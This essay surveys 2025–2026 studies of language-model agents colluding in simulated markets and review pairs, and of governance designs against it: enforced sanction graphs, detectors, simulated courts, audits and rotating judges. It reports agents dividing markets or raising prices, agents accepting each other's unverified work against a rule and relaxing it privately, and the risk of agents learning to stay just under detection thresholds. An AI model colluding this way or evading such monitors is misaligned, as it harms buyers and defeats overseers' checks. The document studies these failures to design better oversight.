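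In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model for two agents that repeatedly set prices. When both were told to maximise long-run profit, they settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level and stressed avoiding price wars in their written reasoning. When both considered only the current round, they priced competitively.

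### Fixing the agents or supervising the group

In their October 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues argue against treating responsibility as only a matter of each agent's own alignment. Developers train and test agents one at a time against human preferences, and checks for toxic or biased output examine one agent's messages. In the phone-case market, each message is harmless because it contains only a price. The harm comes from the pattern of prices, which can arise without the agents communicating. Using more capable agents doesn't reliably fix this, because adding them can make a group perform worse.

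Hu and colleagues therefore want developers to evaluate and monitor the whole group while it runs. AI moderators would handle routine operation, and people would handle ethical dilemmas and exceptions. The team used its own judgement, not tests, to rate systems from ten fields, including software development and financial trading, and found adequate security safeguards in none.

Their replies to critics mostly concern whether such supervision is technically feasible. A stronger objection is that the shops' agents are themselves defective, because their instructions mention only profit. A shop can add a duty to compete to its agent's instructions without waiting for anyone else. Because nobody runs the whole market, assigning responsibility to the system may leave nobody responsible.

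But a shop whose agent keeps competing earns $72 a day in the long run instead of $81, which gives its owner a reason to replace the agent. The duty is also hard to define, since honest competitors match each other's prices too. Instructions can still help, but somebody has to check whether they work and what happens to agents that ignore them.

### Turning rules into a graph

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared written rules with enforced ones in a Cournot market, where sellers choose quantities and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms could each make two products. The main form of collusion was market division, where each firm takes one product and leaves the other to its rival.

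Suppose two firms sell the same two products, and each product's price is $100 minus the number of units sold. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $52, but a different product is cheaper for each firm. When the firms compete, each makes 24 units of its cheaper product and 12 of the other. Both products sell for $64, and each firm earns $720. If the firms divide the market, so that each makes 30 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each earns $900.

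The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares for a product. In this example, concentration rises from 0.56 to 1, an increase of 80%. They measured specialisation by dividing the standard deviation of a firm's output across products by its average output. This rises from 0.33 to 1, an increase of 200%. They combined the two increases into a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), and the division in this example would count as severe.

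In the enforced version, a public file called a manifest lists the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them and the penalties. The states and moves form the governance graph.

| State | How a firm gets there | Consequence | Way back to good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | It starts here | None | Not needed |
| Warning | The detector reports a probable violation | A public notice | The warning expires |
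| Fined | The problem continues | A fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Clean rounds or a credit |
| Suspended | The firms keep coordinating | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
| Credited | It uses a credit earned by good conduct | A lower fine | It returns to Active after a short period |

A detector that uses no language model checks the firms' output against fixed thresholds for simultaneous changes in the same direction, unusually similar quantities, high concentration and high specialisation. If it reports a violation, a second program selects a move in the graph, and a third carries it out if the manifest permits. The system records every step in an append-only log. The firms can still choose their quantities, but each round their agents read a notice with both firms' status, their own fines and advice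 on how to recover.

The graph has no state for an appeal. A firm can change its output or wait for a penalty to expire, but it can't explain, for instance, that it specialises because one product is cheaper for it to make.

Under the design's deterrence rule, the chance of a penalty times its cost must at least equal the gain from colluding. In the example, dividing the market gains each firm $180 a round. A 35% fine on $900 is $315, which is enough if detection is certain. If the detector catches only half the cases, the expected fine is $157.50 and collusion still pays. A 75% fine would be enough at that detection rate.

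### Collusion with no rules, written rules and enforced rules

The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team tested six pairings, three of a model against itself and three of different models. Each pairing ran 15 times under each set of rules, for a total of 90 runs with no rules, 90 with written rules and 90 with enforced rules. The written rules were a notice in the prompt that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions.

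| Measure | No rules | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six pairings. Written rules helped when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, lowering the score from 3.20 to 2.40, but the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini.

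Enforcement relied on actual sanctions as well as the threat of them. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction. It suspended firms only 12 times and rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough. This restraint was probably wise, since suspending one of two firms gives the other a monopoly.

The results are strong evidence that the firms stopped dividing the market, but weaker evidence that buyers gained. The study used concentration and specialisation both to trigger sanctions and to measure their success, and the notices told agents to diversify. An agent could follow that advice and still keep total output low. Lower profits don't show that buyers gained, because the fines themselves reduced profits.

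The comparison also changes several things at once. Agents under enforced rules got fines, regular feedback and specific advice, while agents under written rules got one fixed text. A version with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered. The team set the sizes of the fines and credits after pilot runs in the same kind of market, though it then kept them fixed and used new runs for the results. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents might learn to stay just under fixed thresholds.

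### When instructions worked and penalties didn't

Keppo and colleagues, also using GPT-5-mini, found that written instructions had a very different effect. Two agents with long horizons kept prices 57% above the competitive level without instructions, but prices fell to 29% below it when the agents were given a simple instruction to avoid collusion. The change is large, but each figure is an average of only five runs, and agents that cared only about the current round also priced 29% below the competitive level without the instruction.

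The type of market may explain the difference, though neither experiment tested this. An agent that sets prices can obey by charging less, while one that chooses quantities may regard making more of its cheaper product as ordinary business, even if this divides the market. Keppo and colleagues also note that firms may have little incentive to add such an instruction and that regulators may be unable to verify it.

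Changing a market's structure can reduce collusion and so partly substitute for a rule. With three DeepSeek agents instead of two, prices were 36% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. When one of two agents couldn't see its rival's past prices, the gap was 7%. Pairing a large model with a smaller one barely reduced collusion, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's price. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise found that pairs from different makers colluded about as much as identical ones. To weaken collusion, regulators should therefore rely more on adding sellers and limiting data sharing than on mixing language models.

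Penalties can also fail once agents have settled into a habit. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's programming work. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log. The log was always too long for the message channel, so the only permitted verdict was to reject. But a correct verdict on the quality of the work earned 10 points, so agents could usually gain points by accepting anyway. Once both agents had accepted each other's work twice, Cahyono saved the history and continued it under different conditions.

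| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that points have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Points stop and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures show how often both agents still accepted work without the required log, in 15 histories per model. The unexplained penalty had no clear effect on any model. If it only cancelled the 10 points for a correct verdict, accepting good work earned the same number of points as rejecting it, so a larger penalty might have worked better. The audit message made a large difference only with GPT-6-Luna.

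### When agents don't care about a sanction

A fine of $315 deters a profit-seeking person because they would rather keep the money. A language-model agent loses nothing of its own, and the fine changes its behaviour only if it is taken into account in later decisions, usually through text in the agent's prompt. This may be why naming the violation worked better in Cahyono's experiment than silently deducting points.

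*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes sanctions that depend less on the agent's goals. An operator can close the agent's communication channels, remove its access to shared memory or particular tools, or exclude it from the network. These measures restrict what the agent can do, whether or not it understands why. Fines can also work through the principal, who pays them and can replace or retrain the agent. This requires that the principal be known and the fine be large enough that the principal doesn't accept it as a business expense.

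### A simulated society with courts

The governance graph used fixed rules and an automatic enforcer. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead had language models make the rules and judge the cases. One company and three workers acted twice a month for four simulated months. The company wanted profit, and the workers wanted a combination of cash, higher hourly wages, shorter hours and spending on safety. Workers could negotiate, strike or sue. DeepSeek-Chat played all the parties and ran the legal system.

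Each version ran six times. Workers' average welfare score was 58.75 without law and 67.52 when the simulation started without law but allowed new laws to develop. The benefit is uncertain because the difference of about 9 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 11.8 in the version without law. When a new law closed one loophole, the company tended to look for another, and a fixed set of rules like the governance graph could not have adapted to this.

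Wang and colleagues also made the courts biased, by giving every ruling or new law in the workers' favour a 70% chance of going to the company instead. Workers then filed an average of 3.7 lawsuits instead of 7, while the company filed 4.3 instead of 0.8. Fewer complaints can therefore mean that people have given up on the court. In another version, suing cost a worker $200 and counted as a day's absence, and average welfare was 69.6 instead of 74.7. That difference, too, is small compared with the variation between runs.

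The agents in this society simulated people with their own interests, so the study doesn't directly test agents acting on someone else's behalf. Its account of how law works also depends on how one model portrays the behavior of companies, workers and judges.

### Separating the powers

If the same people write the rules, run the system and judge violations, outsiders have little protection against them. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) applies this idea to single agents, which often plan a task, carry it out and evaluate the result themselves. The paper proposes three separate branches. Legislation sets the task and its limits in programs on a blockchain, execution takes place on protected hardware, and adjudication checks the result before anyone can use it. Difficult cases go to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation run by programs on the blockchain.

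The paper comes from the NetX Foundation and has not gone through peer review. It describes how the system should handle a cross-border financial settlement, from the client's request to the final payment, as an illustration, not a trial. The attack and deception rates that Ruan cites as evidence of the problem come from other groups' studies, so they don't show that his design would solve it. The design gives a central role to a token called $NETX, which could give its holders a financial interest in the rules.

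| Work | What the researchers measured | What remains a design or an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| *Institutional AI* | Market division, profits and sanctions in 90 runs for each set of rules | Use beyond two-firm markets, resistance to deliberate evasion |
| *Law in Silico* | Welfare and lawsuits in six runs per version | Whether agents acting for principals would behave the same way |
| *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* | No performance figures for the settlement example | The three branches, the DAO and the token system |

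The branches of an institution are independent only if different people control them and a rule prevents any of them from replacing the others at will. Agoran has three branches, but they all belong to one broker. The governance graph has separate programs for detecting violations, choosing sanctions and applying them, but the same team wrote all three.

### Errors and incentives of the resolver

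A detector can be wrong even if nobody interferes with it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their thresholds to keep false alarms low, but they report no error rate. Even a detector that wrongly accuses an honest firm in only 2% of rounds has about a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50 rounds. An AI judge could consider explanations, but it would have the biases described earlier, and Hu and colleagues warn that such a judge can reinforce the agents' own errors.

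How the resolver earns money also affects its incentives. If a platform keeps the fines, it gains from finding violations. If it earns a commission on sales, it may gain from ignoring collusion that raises prices. In the phone-case example, a 10% commission would bring in $19.20 a day at the competitive price and $19.80 at the higher one. A fixed fee would remove the incentive to ignore collusion, and fines could go to the harmed buyers instead of the platform.

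A resolver may also collude with a party. The closest evidence comes from Cahyono's pairs of agents, in which each agent judged the other's work and depended on the other's verdict. Some pairs openly agreed to relax the rule, while in others one agent began relaxing it privately. A platform can remove the most obvious reason to collude by ensuring that no agent judges a party that will later judge it.

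### Human appeal, audit and rotation

A market like the one in *Institutional AI* should allow appeals to a human, which can correct wrongful fines. But appeals do little about collusion, because the people who could appeal are the ones who gained. Neither phone-case shop has a reason to complain about earning $81, and the buyers don't know that the agents have ended a price war. To address collusion, an appeal procedure would have to let outsiders, such as a consumer group or a competition authority, see price records and bring cases. Filing should be cheap, because a buyer who overpays by $3 won't risk $200 to get it back.

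Under the division of work that Hu and colleagues propose, human moderators see only exceptional cases. They could easily miss collusion, because a market without disputes looks routine, so they also need to inspect some undisputed settlements. Suppose 10 of a platform's 200 settlements harm outsiders. A random sample of 20 has about a 66% chance of including at least one harmful one. The moderator still has to recognise the harm, which may be visible only when several settlements are read together.

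The log in the governance-graph experiment could help an auditor check whether the programs followed the manifest, but not whether the thresholds were fair or the detector caught every kind of collusion. For that, an auditor needs a separate measure, such as the prices buyers paid, that doesn't trigger sanctions and that the agents have no special reason to manipulate.

Replacing a judge often fails to end collusion if the other agent remembers it. When Cahyono replaced one agent of a colluding pair and kept awarding points, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with Gemini. When both agents were new, it developed in 2 of 15 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 4 of 15 with Gemini. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the new agent came from a different maker.

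However, the newcomer always began by rejecting unverified work, so no pair colluded in the first episode after the change. This favours drawing a new judge for every case over replacing judges once a year. The new judge shouldn't inherit private notes from its predecessor, but it can still read published rulings so that similar cases get similar results. The remaining agent kept accepting unverified work even when its new partner refused, so an operator also has to reset or retrain that agent.

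Repairing the rule was the most effective change in Cahyono's experiment. The original rule had made it impossible to approve good work, and the agents had learned to ignore the rule. When the channel could carry complete logs, agents that had previously colluded read them and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. An auditor should therefore check whether an honest agent can follow the rule and still do its job before increasing penalties or replacing judges.
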